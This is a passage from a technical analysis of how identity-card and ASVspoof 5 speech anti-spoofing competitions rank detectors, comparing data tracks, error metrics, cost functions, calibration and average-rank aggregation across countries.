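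The plastic cards could explain part of this. Idiap kept the competition's training images, in which plastic cards count as genuine. If it also kept their labels, it trained its detector to accept cards that the open-set track treats as attacks. But at the threshold for its EER, the detector accepted about 6,000 attacks, of which at most 3,000 can have been plastic cards, so something else must also have gone wrong. The team mentions no composites or Latin American cards in the data it added, and that data raised the share of genuine images in training from 25% to about 77%. Training mostly on genuine cards can make a detector accept attacks too readily, though changing the threshold would correct a simple shift in its scores.

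IDVC, by contrast, improved from 74.71% to 67.80% after replacing the 12,000 shared images with about 140,000 private ones, most of them of Chilean cards. It improved only at the stricter operating points. BPCER100 fell from 91.33% to 76.44%, while BPCER10 rose from 46.86% to 52.30% and the EER got slightly worse. The labels also changed, and IDVC switched its network from DINOv2 to a Swin Transformer, so the gain of seven points can't be credited to the data.

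The organisers' baselines are better evidence because all three use the same network, MobileViTv2, and the same 64,933 genuine training images. Baseline 1 was trained on private attacks and Baseline 2 on public ones. Baseline 2 was only half a point worse than Baseline 1, with less than half as many training images in total. Baseline 3 added the 55,514 public attacks to the private ones, which gave it the most data, but it was 4.5 points worse than Baseline 1. Each figure comes from one trained model and could change if the model were retrained from a different random start. Still, the comparison suggests that private genuine cards mattered more than a large number of attacks, and it does not support the idea that adding images always helps.

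### Closed and open conditions in ASVspoof 5

A speech competition offers a cleaner comparison between shared and unrestricted training data. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with a closed condition (a fixed-data track) and an open condition (an open-set track). Both conditions used the same recordings and labels in the final test. One task was to tell genuine speech from speech that a computer had synthesised or converted into another person's voice. A second task combined this with checking who was speaking.

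In the closed condition, teams trained their detectors on 182,357 recordings from 400 speakers, with eight kinds of fake. The test had 680,774 recordings from 737 other speakers and 16 other kinds of fake, so a team that used only the supplied data had seen none of the attacks before. Some fakes also had distortions added to fool detectors, and the organisers compressed some of the test recordings.

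The closed condition was also stricter than the fixed-data track for identity cards, because it excluded pre-trained models. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a longer evaluation of the same contest, explains that large speech models learn from enormous collections of recordings, which may include the voices the organisers used to make the fakes. It is unfair to compare a team that has such a model with one that doesn't, or teams that have different models.

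The open condition allowed pre-trained models and outside data as long as no speaker or recording overlapped with the test set. This ruled out models trained on LibriLight, a large collection of audiobook recordings. The organisers had removed LibriSpeech speakers from the test set so that teams could use models trained on that smaller collection. An organiser of an identity-card competition could hardly check private archives for overlap, but could at least apply the rule to public datasets and pre-trained models.

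Eleven named teams entered both conditions of the detection task. The rankings follow the organisers' cost measure, so they don't always match the order of the EERs.

| Team | Closed: place | Closed: EER | Open: place | Open: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T47 | 2 | 9.18% | 26 | 9.18% |
| T45 | 4 | 14.33% | 1 | 2.59% |
| T13 | 5 | 14.75% | 6 | 4.50% |
| T46 | 8 | 20.45% | 23 | 9.36% |
| T23 | 9 | 20.13% | 4 | 4.16% |
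| T35 | 12 | 23.42% | 11 | 5.93% |
| T19 | 15 | 24.59% | 15 | 6.06% |
| T27 | 21 | 26.17% | 3 | 3.42% |
| T41 | 23 | 26.28% | 28 | 10.45% |
| T06 | 24 | 28.41% | 7 | 5.02% |
| T53 | 33 | 44.94% | 34 | 44.94% |

Nine of the eleven teams cut their EER by more than half in the open condition. The other two, T47 and T53, did not improve and were the only ones that used no pre-trained model there. T32 won the closed condition with an EER of 8.61%, which would have been a mediocre result in the open condition.

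The order of the eleven teams also changed a great deal between the two conditions, with a rank correlation of about 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The team that does best with limited data is evidently not always the one that does best with a large pre-trained model, so an organiser who wants to identify both has to run both tracks.

### What changed between the two conditions

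Even within one team, the fall in EER from the closed to the open condition doesn't measure the effect of data alone. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the systems entered by team T45. The team combined four fairly small networks in the closed condition. For the open condition, it combined twelve systems built on wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model, and added recordings from an earlier ASVspoof contest and its "own business data". The team's EER fell from 31.80% to 2.06% on speech from MaryTTS, an older program that joins snippets of real recordings, but only from 28.99% to 9.62% on speech from YourTTS, a voice-cloning system.

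T46's tests suggest that data may account for less of the gain than the final scores imply. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the part of the test set used for feedback during the contest. On that part, the organisers' baseline network had an EER of 16.32% with four seconds of speech per recording, and 12.28% when the team gave it ten seconds. When the team put a pre-trained model in front of the network and added about 500 hours of fakes it had made itself, the EER was 12.33%, although the cost measure improved a little. The advantage of the open condition appeared mainly when the team combined several systems, which gave an EER of 4.97%, compared with 8.01% in the closed condition.

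The choice of pre-trained model also affects detection error. Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, put the same classifier on top of four such models and left the models unchanged. On the development data, the EER ranged from 3.30% with wav2vec 2.0 to 11.16% with HuBERT. The result therefore depends on how a model was pre-trained as well as on the extra data it was trained on.

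Later work on the ASVspoof 5 data supports this. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) found that models pre-trained on a more limited dataset beat larger general-purpose ones on several kinds of attack. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a cost of 0.092 on the combined task, which would have come second in the open condition, behind T45's 0.076. The system used one pre-trained model and no additional training recordings. However, it was also trained on the seven types of compression that occur in the test. Entrants in 2024 could not have taken these from a published description of the results.

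Unrestricted training data did not make the detectors generalize well, either. After the contest, Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open-condition systems on samples from five other speech datasets. The systems had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5, but more than 10% in 19 of the 20 tests on the other datasets.

### How to separate data from method

Let $s(m,d)$ be the score of method $m$ after training on data $d$. An open-set track measures team A's method on A's data and team B's method on B's data. The difference between their scores has two parts:

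$$s(A,a)-s(B,b) = \big[s(A,a)-s(A,b)\big] + \big[s(A,b)-s(B,b)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the data while keeping A's method, and the second is the effect of changing the method while keeping B's data. Both contain $s(A,b)$, the score of A's method trained on B's data, which nobody has measured. Incode beat IDVC by 53 points, and the table is consistent with any division of those points between data and method. More teams would not help separate the two effects, because each brings both a new method and a new archive.

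Separating the effect of a method from the effect of its training data requires training several methods on several datasets. Chen and colleagues trained each of three network designs on four selections of data, but they published only the combined result of all twelve systems. Publishing a separate equal error rate (EER) for each system would have shown how much the business data added to each design.

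Wang and colleagues trained the same detector on each of seven selections from three ASVspoof training sets, used alone and in combination, and tested it on 14 collections. The EER over all the test recordings ranged from 12.65% to 25.95%, so the choice of training data alone could halve the error. The 2015 and 2024 sets together worked best, and adding the 2019 set to them made the result worse.

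A competition could get similar evidence from teams that will not share their data. The organiser publishes a reference network with its complete training program, and each open-set team submits three detectors:

1. its own method trained on its own data
2. its own method trained on the shared data
3. the reference network trained on its own data

The organiser adds the reference network trained on the shared data and scores all four combinations of method and training data with the same labels. Suppose a company's method has an AV_Rank of 15% when trained on the company's own archive and 55% when trained on the shared data, while the reference network has 20% and 60%. Training on the archive then lowers AV_Rank by 40 points, and using the company's method lowers it by 5. If the reference network had scored 45% with the archive, the archive would lower its AV_Rank by only 15 points, compared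 with 40 for the company's method, so part of the benefit would depend on using the method and the archive together.

A company has an incentive to train the reference network badly so that its own method looks better. The organiser can reduce this risk by supplying a training program that the company runs unchanged, but the organiser can't fully check which images the company trains on. Training each detector from three or more random starts would show how much the scores vary by chance.

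The same approach could answer the question that Tapia and colleagues set for their open-set track. A team can measure the effect of quantity by training one network on a tenth, a third and all of its archive, and the effect of variety by changing the number of countries while keeping the number of images constant. The organisers have a large private archive and could run both experiments without entrants.

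### Who can enter, and who can check the result

A university can enter a fixed-data track without collecting identity cards, which probably explains why the 2025 results list eight teams in that track and five in the open-set track. Invented cards also avoid most of the privacy problems, although their faces come from datasets of real people, who may not have expected to appear on a card.

The speech competition did not have this imbalance. Its detection task drew 31 entries in the closed condition and 34 in the open one, because strong pre-trained speech models are free to download. An open-set track favours companies only where the useful data are private, as they are for identity cards. An organiser can counter the companies' advantage by accepting university teams that borrow a company's data, or by releasing a better shared training set.

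Reproducing a result requires the training data, the method and the test. Tapia and colleagues describe the 2025 shared training set for identity cards as public, so a researcher could rebuild Dragons' detector fairly closely but could not score it on the hidden test. According to IJCB, only registered teams receive the new training set for 2026, which makes rebuilding a detector harder. Nobody outside Incode can rebuild the open-set winner, and IJCB reports that the organisers deleted the submitted models.

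ASVspoof 5 is easier to check because YorVoice's *ASVspoof 5* (2024) lists the whole database as a public download from December 2024 under an open licence. Researchers still use the closed condition to compare new designs, as in *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026). But the test is no longer hidden, and knowledge of it can easily enter training, as it did with the later system trained on the test's types of compression.

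The speech organisers also withhold a team's name from the results unless it submits a valid description of its system. Even so, 26 of the 65 entries in the detection task came without one and are unnamed. The rule would suit an open-set track for identity cards, where companies enter largely to have their names at the top of the table. The description should include the number of genuine images and of each kind of attack, as Incode's does. Companies that won't release a model could still let the organiser keep a copy, so that the organiser can test last year's winner on new cards.

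## Choosing the operating point and the ranking score

Each entry has an APCER and a BPCER at every threshold, but a ranking needs one number per entry. Organisers have reduced the two error rates to one number in several ways, and the choice can change which entry wins.

### Two detectors and six kinds of score

Two invented detectors show how far the ranking scores can disagree. Detector A separates genuine cards from attacks perfectly, except for one species that makes up 10% of the attacks and that it scores higher than any genuine card. Detector B has no such weakness, but its scores for genuine cards and attacks follow overlapping normal distributions with the same spread and means 1.81 standard deviations apart. The test has equal numbers of genuine cards and attacks.

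| Score | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
| EER | 10% | 18.2% | A |
| Mean of the two errors (ACER) | 5% | 18.2% | A |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.95 | 0.82 | A |
| BPCER10 | 0% | 29.8% | A |
| BPCER100 | 100% | 69.6% | B |
| AV_Rank | 80% | 53.8% | B |
| Expected cost, with ASVspoof 5's weights | 0.10 | 0.49 | A |

Each detector uses its own best threshold for ACER, F1 and expected cost. Detector A is better on five of the scores, although it accepts every attack of one species.

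Ranking by **EER** favors detectors whose two error rates are low at the threshold where they are equal. It requires no assumptions about how serious each type of error is, but it doesn't show how a detector performs at any other threshold.

**AUC** rewards scoring genuine inputs above attacks across all thresholds. It equals one minus the average BPCER over all values of APCER from 0 to 100%, so the region where APCER is below 10% gets only a tenth of the weight. A detector can gain as much from improving at an APCER of 60%, where nobody would use it, as at 2%. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) defends AUC by proving that it measures expected loss under certain ways of choosing thresholds, for example if users decide what share of inputs to flag and every share is equally likely. A bank with ten clerks for manual checks might well choose its threshold by the share it can flag, but that share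 would be small.

**ACER** averages the two error rates at one threshold, so it doesn't show how the errors are split between them. A detector with an APCER of 39% and a BPCER of 1% has the same ACER as one with 20% for both. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that this mean is an expected cost in which mistakes on the rarer class are given proportionally more weight. If 1% of a bank's applicants are attackers, ACER gives one accepted attack 99 times the weight of one rejected customer. That may be about right for some banks, but an organiser should choose the ratio deliberately.

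**F1 at a fixed threshold**, which the DeepID challenge used, tests the decisions a detector would actually make, but it depends on the mix of inputs. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and rejects 10% of genuine cards has an F1 for the attack class of 0.84 on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 genuine cards, but 0.57 if the test has only 100 attacks. Ferrer adds that when two systems have the same expected cost, F1 is higher for the one that assigns more inputs to the class of interest, correctly or not. On 100 attacks and 100 genuine cards, missing 20 attacks alone gives an F1 of 0.889, while rejecting 20 genuine cards alone gives 0.909. DeepID averaged F1 over both classes, which removes this difference when the classes are equal in size.

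**BPCER at a fixed APCER** is closest to how a bank would state a requirement, such as letting through at most 1% of fakes. It doesn't show what happens at any other APCER, and Ferrer objects that it holds every system to the same limit, even when a different threshold would give a better trade-off. In the 2025 fixed-data track, for example, lowering the APCER from 5% to 1% raised the BPCER of Dragons, the winner, by 37 percentage points and that of IDCH by 20. A bank that weighed its costs would be more reluctant to make that change with Dragons' detector, but BPCER100 compares both detectors at an APCER of 1%.

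**Expected cost** favours detectors whose mistakes do little total damage, given how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The organiser has to state those assumptions, and a user who weighs the mistakes differently may prefer another detector.

### AV_Rank

The identity-card series combines three BPCER values:

$$\text{AV\_Rank} = 0.2\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{10} + 0.3\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{20} + 0.5\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{100}.$$

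For Incode, the 2025 open-set winner, this gives

$$0.2 \times 2.56 + 0.3 \times 9.08 + 0.5 \times 23.04 = 0.512 + 2.724 + 11.520 = 14.756,$$

or 14.76% after rounding. Tapia and colleagues call the result an "average ranking", but it averages error rates and contains no ranks. An entry's AV_Rank therefore stays the same whoever else competes. It can be read as the average BPCER over a group of customers in which 20% tolerate an APCER of 10%, 30% tolerate 5% and half tolerate only 1%.

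Tapia and colleagues chose the weights to emphasise high-security uses. BPCER100 has a weight of 0.5, but its share of the score can be larger because it is always at least as large as the other two values, and it accounts for 78% of Incode's score.

The scale also needs a reference point. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends reporting the score of a system that doesn't use its inputs. A detector that scores at random rejects 90%, 95% and 99% of genuine cards at the three operating points, so its AV_Rank is 96%. The 2024 entries did poorly by this standard. All figures are percentages, and the last column uses weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead of the official ones.

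| 2024 entry | EER | BPCER10 | BPCER20 | BPCER100 | AV_Rank | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous_V1 | 21.87 | 46.06 | 65.82 | 90.70 | 74.30 | 81.3 |
| IDVC_V1 | 22.96 | 65.40 | 74.60 | 84.38 | 77.65 | 80.5 |
| IDVC_V2 | 25.91 | 66.10 | 74.42 | 86.16 | 78.62 | 81.8 |
| Anonymous_V2 | 29.01 | 63.36 | 76.82 | 92.22 | 81.82 | 86.3 |
| FRIFE | 44.09 | 87.96 | 93.06 | 99.92 | 95.47 | 97.4 |
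| SecureID | 50.63 | 90.94 | 95.42 | 99.42 | 96.52 | 97.8 |

Tapia and colleagues give the winner's AV_Rank as 74.80% in their abstract and 74.30% in their table. The three BPCER values match the table's figure, apart from rounding. SecureID did slightly worse than random scores would. The table leaves out team Asmodeus's two models, which gave every image the same score. Such a model can keep its APCER below 10% only by rejecting every image, so its AV_Rank would be 100%.

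### When the weights change the winner

In 2024, Anonymous_V1 beat IDVC_V1 by 3.35 points on the ranking score, although IDVC_V1 was 6.32 points better at the strictest operating point, BPCER100. IDVC_V1 would have won with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the last being the weight on BPCER100. If the weights on the two looser operating points keep their official ratio of 2 to 3, IDVC_V1 wins when the weight on BPCER100 exceeds 0.67.

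The official result seems more sensible. At an APCER of 1%, both detectors rejected more than 84% of genuine cards, so no bank could have used either at that setting. At 10%, Anonymous_V1 rejected 46% and IDVC_V1 65%. These rates are still poor, but the difference might matter to some users. When all the entries are weak, weighting the strictest point heavily mostly rewards differences between unusable settings.

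In the 2025 fixed-data track, IDVC ranked fifth by EER and seventh by AV_Rank, counting the organisers' baseline. Its EER was lower than that of Asmodeus (22.41% against 24.01%), but at an APCER of 1% IDVC rejected more genuine cards (91.33% against 80.73%).

The top of the open-set track was even more sensitive to the choice of score. Incode had the lowest BPCER10, the organisers' Baseline 1 the lowest BPCER20, and their Baseline 2 the lowest BPCER100. If all three had equal weights, Baseline 1 would have come first by 0.03 points. Incode comes first for any BPCER100 weight between 0.46 and 0.80, if the other two weights keep their ratio. The official weight is near the lower end of that range. Tapia and colleagues had used the same weights in 2024, so they did not choose them to suit the 2025 entries.

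### Thresholds set on the test data

To calculate BPCER100, the organiser uses the test labels to find, for each entry, the threshold that lets through exactly 1% of the attacks. A bank does not know which of tomorrow's applicants are attackers, so it has to choose a threshold on old data and keep it. Ferrer and colleagues consider EER, AUC and error rates of this kind unsuitable when the user will receive a decision and not a score, because these measures leave out the choice of threshold, which can go wrong.

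In *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested how well a fixed threshold carries over to unseen attacks. They trained small networks to recognise textured contact lenses, chose each network's threshold on 240 validation images to balance the two error rates, and applied it unchanged to the test images. Their best network, ZACH-ViT, accepted 30.6% of familiar attacks and 47.7% of unseen ones, while its BPCER was about 32% in both cases. A buyer could not have seen from the EER on unseen attacks, 38.9%, that the deterioration was entirely in the share of attacks accepted.

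The ZACH-ViT variant that divided the image into smaller patches had the lowest EER of the four variants on all test images together, 33.7% against 35.2% for the standard version. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. At the threshold carried over from validation, the variant accepted the most attacks (46.8% against 39.1% for the standard version) but rejected fewer genuine users (23.8% against 32.1%), so the average of the two error rates was almost the same for both versions. A buyer who chose the variant for its EER would still get a less secure system than expected.

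A competition can test the choice of threshold by asking each team to submit a threshold with its detector, or by setting thresholds on separate data, as the organisers of the 2021 face-mask contest did. The organisers of the identity-card series could set thresholds on a progress set and apply them to the final set, but the APCER on the final set would then rarely be exactly 1%. A detector with a threshold set for 1% that reached 3% would have a lower BPCER than it would at 1%, so the organisers would need a score that includes both error rates.

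### Minimum and actual cost

Expected cost is such a score. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $C_a$ the cost of accepting an attack and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a genuine input. At threshold $t$, the expected cost per input is

$$C_r(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{BPCER}(t) + C_a\,\pi\,\mathrm{APCER}(t).$$

For ASVspoof 5, the 2024 speech contest, Wang and colleagues assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech. With $C_r = 1$ and $C_a = 10$, the expected cost is $0.95\,\mathrm{BPCER} + 0.5\,\mathrm{APCER}$. A program that accepts everything has a cost of 0.5, and one that rejects everything has a cost of 0.95. Dividing by the smaller of these gives the normalised detection cost:

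$$\mathrm{DCF}(t) = 1.9\,\mathrm{BPCER}(t) + \mathrm{APCER}(t).$$

A detector with a cost of 1 performs as badly as one that accepts every recording. A detector that gives every recording the same score has a minimum cost of 1, so the organiser needs no special rule for it.

The minimum cost is the lowest value of $\mathrm{DCF}(t)$ at any threshold on the test data. Wang and colleagues ranked the entries in the detection task by it. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed in advance, and it assumes that each score is a log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. Accepting is the cheaper decision when

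$$\frac{p(\text{recording}\mid\text{genuine})}{p(\text{recording}\mid\text{fake})} > \frac{C_a\,\pi}{C_r(1-\pi)} = \frac{1}{1.9},$$

so the threshold for the logarithm is $-\ln 1.9 \approx -0.64$.

| Condition and place | Team | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 1 | T32 | 0.2436 | 0.9956 |
| Closed, 2 | T47 | 0.2660 | 0.3380 |
| Closed, 3 | T24 | 0.2975 | 0.2976 |
| Closed, 4 | T45 | 0.3948 | 1.0000 |
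| Closed, 5 | T13 | 0.4025 | 0.4218 |
| Open, 1 | T45 | 0.0750 | 1.0000 |
| Open, 2 | T36 | 0.0936 | 1.0000 |
| Open, 3 | T27 | 0.0937 | 0.1375 |

The five best closed-condition systems all had a minimum cost below 0.5, but the winners of both conditions had an actual cost at or near 1. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1. All such scores are above the fixed threshold of −0.64, so these systems accepted every recording, genuine or fake.

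An actual cost of 1 therefore reflects the units of the scores more than the quality of the detector. A team could have calibrated its scores, which means converting them to log-likelihood ratios by fitting a simple function on labelled data. The organisers encouraged this but did not require it. A conversion that keeps the recordings in the same order doesn't change the minimum cost, so calibration could not improve a team's place. Ranking by actual cost would have put T24 first in the closed condition and T27 first in the open one, but the other teams would presumably then have calibrated their scores too.

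The teams whose scores were closer to log-likelihood ratios give a better idea of how much a fixed threshold raises the cost. T24's cost barely rose, while T47's rose by 27% and T27's by 47%. Increases that large could easily change the ranking in a close contest.

Leaving out the actual cost can give a misleading picture of a system. The abstract of *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum cost of 0.115 and an EER of 4.04%. These figures match those of team T43 in the organisers' table, which also lists an actual cost of 0.5729. Anyone who used that system with the standard threshold would have had a cost about five times the one in the abstract.

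Wang and colleagues also report a measure of calibration that does not depend on one set of costs. With $B$ genuine scores $s_i$ and $S$ scores $s_j$ for fakes, it is

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}} = \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-s_i}\right) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j}\ln\!\left(1+e^{s_j}\right)\right].$$

A system that always gives a score of 0, meaning no evidence either way, has a value of 1. Confident mistakes raise the value sharply. T24 had 0.42 and T32 had 0.95, though T32 had the lower minimum cost. This measure suits an organiser who does not know what costs users will have.

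### Costs for an identity-card check

A cost calculation can also show who would want each of the operating points in AV_Rank. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from attackers, and uses Incode's detector with its 2025 error rates. Lowering the APCER from 10% to 5% stops five more attacks and rejects about 645 more genuine customers, or 129 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it from 5% to 1% stops four more attacks and rejects about 1,380 more genuine customers, or roughly 346 for each.

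The strictest point is therefore worth using only if accepting one fake costs more than rejecting 346 customers. That is plausible if each rejected customer just goes to a clerk for a €2 check, because the bank would then break even if each fake cost it about €700. It is much less plausible if most rejected customers go to another bank. Half of AV_Rank's weight is on the strictest point, which suits only a bank in the first situation.

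### Pooled attacks and the worst species

All these scores also depend on whether the organiser pools the attacks, as the identity-card series does, or uses the worst species. ISO/IEC take the rate of the most successful species within a given attack potential. The choice can make a very large difference to BPCER100. Suppose a detector produces these results at some threshold:

| Species | Attacks | Accepted | APCER |
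|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Screens | 390 | 0 | 0% |
| Cards with a replaced portrait | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All attacks pooled | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The detector meets the 1% limit on pooled attacks. If it rejects 4% of genuine cards at this threshold, its BPCER100 is at most 4%. But to meet the limit for every species, the organiser would have to raise the threshold until the detector rejected all ten of those cards. If the detector then also rejected 70% of genuine cards, the BPCER100 for the worst species would be 70%.

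If a test has the same mix of attacks as a bank's current traffic, the pooled rate estimates the share of current attacks that get through. But attackers repeat what works, so the mix will probably shift towards the species that the detector misses. A security ranking is therefore better based on each detector's rate for the species it misses most often.

Ranking detectors by their worst APCER across species needs more data, however. If a detector catches all ten attacks of a species, its true APCER for that species could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 independent attacks without a miss. The highest of several measured rates also tends to be too high by chance. If ten species each had a true APCER of 5% and were tested with 100 attacks each, the worst measured rate would average about 8.5%. An organiser should therefore set a minimum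 number of attacks per species and publish results for rarer species separately, outside the ranking.

Limiting the comparison to a given attack potential also keeps it fair. Otherwise, one very expensive forgery that defeats every detector would give them all a worst-case APCER of 100% and make the ranking useless.

### One score for the ranking and the full curves for readers

A competition still needs a single score, announced before it opens. Without one, a close contest like the 2025 open-set track would have several possible winners, and the organisers could choose among them after seeing the results. Teams also need to know what to optimise. For an identity-card competition, the best score is probably an expected cost at thresholds fixed in advance, using stated assumptions about attacks and costs and the APCER of the worst species. AV_Rank is simpler and allows comparison with earlier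 editions.

Some requirements work better as entry conditions than as terms in the score. Tapia and colleagues report that some 2025 models took one or two minutes per image, which is too slow for opening an account online. AV_Rank does not include speed. A time limit would exclude such models without requiring organizers to decide how to weigh speed against BPCER.

The full curves help readers whose needs differ from the organiser's assumptions. A bank that tolerates an APCER of 3% can read off the BPCER at that point and see whether two detectors swap ranks at nearby operating points. Tapia and colleagues publish DET curves for all attacks together, for each species and for each country, which give readers more information than a table of winners. But readers cannot read a printed curve to a tenth of a percentage point, and a DET curve does not show the threshold at each point.

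A downloadable table would solve both problems. For each entry, it would list the number of accepted attacks of each species and the number of rejected genuine cards at a few hundred thresholds. NIST gave the TrojAI teams similar counts at 101 thresholds. The table would contain no images or scores for individual images, and readers could use it to calculate expected costs, worst-species rates or an AV_Rank with other weights.

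## Average rank and the uncertainty of a place in the table

Organisers who test detectors on cards from several countries, or on several datasets, have to combine the results into one ranking, and the method they choose can change the winner. Even with a fixed method, a detector's rank depends partly on which cards the organisers happened to photograph.

### Three rankings of the same six models

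A system's average rank is the mean of the places it takes on several datasets or conditions. If $r_{ij}$ is the place of system $j$ on dataset $i$, and there are $N$ datasets, then

$$\bar R_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}.$$

Despite its name, AV_Rank is not an average rank. However, Tapia and colleagues published an AV_Rank for each country in the 2024 identity-card competition, which is enough to calculate an average rank. The table gives these AV_Rank figures in percent for the six usable models, with each model's place in brackets. Lower figures are better.

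| Model | Chile | Guatemala | Panama | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous_V1 | 59.71 (4) | 45.99 (2) | 37.58 (1) | 76.94 (1) |
| IDVC_V1 | 9.07 (2) | 41.25 (1) | 59.13 (3) | 87.07 (3) |
| IDVC_V2 | 4.34 (1) | 53.31 (3) | 52.77 (2) | 89.06 (4) |
| Anonymous_V2 | 52.77 (3) | 73.05 (4) | 62.53 (4) | 78.83 (2) |
| FRIFE | 94.84 (6) | 97.85 (6) | 96.77 (5) | 95.30 (5) |
| SecureID | 93.23 (5) | 96.62 (5) | 97.47 (6) | 98.69 (6) |

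Anonymous_V1 has an average rank of (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.0, and IDVC_V1 has (2 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25. One could instead average the four country scores, or pool all the images and calculate one AV_Rank, as the organisers did for the official ranking.

| Model | Average rank | Mean of country scores | All images pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous_V1 | 2.00 | 55.1 | 74.30 |
| IDVC_V1 | 2.25 | 49.1 | 77.65 |
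| IDVC_V2 | 2.50 | 49.9 | 78.62 |
| Anonymous_V2 | 3.25 | 66.8 | 81.82 |
| FRIFE | 5.50 | 96.2 | 95.47 |
| SecureID | 5.50 | 96.5 | 96.52 |

Anonymous_V1 is first by average rank and on pooled images, but third by the mean of the country scores, behind both IDVC models. The difference comes from Chile, where IDVC_V1 was 50.6 points better than Anonymous_V1. That gap counts in full toward the mean, but only as two places toward average rank. Without Chile, Anonymous_V1 would also lead by the mean, with 53.5 against 62.5. IDVC is based in Santiago and may have had more Chilean cards to train on.

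Average rank limits the influence of one unusual country, but it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. First and second place are 1.9 points apart in Mexico, while second and third are 43.7 points apart in Chile, yet both gaps count as one place. Average rank is most useful when the scores are not on a common scale, for example when one dataset is scored by an error rate and another by a cost function. All four countries have the same kind of score, so the mean is at least as defensible here.

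### Why the pooled errors are higher

Anonymous_V1's pooled AV_Rank is higher than its AV_Rank in three of the four countries, and its pooled BPCER100 of 90.7% is higher than in any single country. This is possible because each country table uses its own thresholds, while the pooled result uses one threshold for all four.

Suppose a detector scores genuine cards from country X between 0.6 and 0.9, and attacks there between 0.1 and 0.5. In country Y, it scores genuine cards between 0.3 and 0.5 and attacks between 0.05 and 0.25. Thresholds of 0.55 in X and 0.28 in Y separate genuine cards from attacks without error. But a threshold of 0.55 in both countries rejects every genuine card from Y, and a threshold of 0.28 in both accepts many attacks in X.

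The difference between the pooled score and the mean of the country scores shows roughly how much a common threshold worsens the result. It is 19 points for Anonymous_V1 and 29 for IDVC_V1, but less than one point for the organisers' Baseline 1. The scores of IDVC_V1 were probably the least consistent from country to country, which would explain why it ranks first by the mean but not on the pooled images.

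A bank that uses one threshold for all customers needs the pooled result. A bank that recognises the document type first can set a threshold for each country, so the country scores, weighted by its number of customers in each, are more relevant. A bank with only Chilean customers needs only the Chilean column, where IDVC_V2, third in the official ranking, was clearly the best entry.

### How other entrants affect an average rank

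*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats a ranking over several datasets as an election, with each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Average rank then gives the same order as the Borda count, in which each voter gives no points to the last candidate, one to the next, and so on up to the first. With six models, a first place is worth five points. Anonymous_V1 gets 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 16 points and IDVC_V1 gets 15.

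A known weakness of the Borda count is that other candidates can change the order of the top two. If IDVC had not submitted its second model, IDVC_V2, then Anonymous_V1 and IDVC_V1 would have tied with an average rank of 1.75. IDVC_V2 pushed Anonymous_V1 down one place in Chile and IDVC_V1 down one place in both Chile and Panama, so IDVC_V1 finished behind Anonymous_V1.

A team could also use this effect deliberately. Suppose IDVC had added a copy of IDVC_V1 that was one point worse in every country. The copy would never beat the original, but it would beat Anonymous_V1 in Chile and Guatemala, which would worsen Anonymous_V1's average rank from 2.0 to 2.5. IDVC_V1 would then win with 2.25. To prevent this, organisers can choose one model per team before calculating the ranks. If they keep only each team's better model, the two leaders tie at 1.5.

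Average rank is also harder to manipulate than the mean score. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train a given model on to bring it to the top, assuming it then scored perfectly on each of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median over 22 language models was 16 subjects when the ranking used the mean score. The median was 44.5 when the ranking used the mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank if there are no ties.

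The 2024 country scores show the same pattern on a small scale. If Anonymous_V2 had a perfect score in Mexico, the mean of its country scores would fall to 47.1 and it would take first place. Under average rank, a perfect score in any one country would not move it into first place.

HELM, a benchmark suite for language models, originally used mean win rate because its tests had different scales. According to Gordienko and colleagues, a 2025 version switched to mean scores, partly because the win rate depended on which models were compared. Another option is pairwise majority, which compares two systems by the number of datasets on which each is better. Other entrants can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 2024, Anonymous_V1 and IDVC_V1 each beat the other on two countries, and neither lost to any other model, so pairwise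 majority leaves them tied.

### Testing average ranks

With only four countries, the order could easily be different in four others. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Friedman test for comparing several systems on several datasets. It starts from the assumption that all the systems are equally good, so that any order is equally likely on each dataset. For $k$ systems on $N$ datasets, the statistic is

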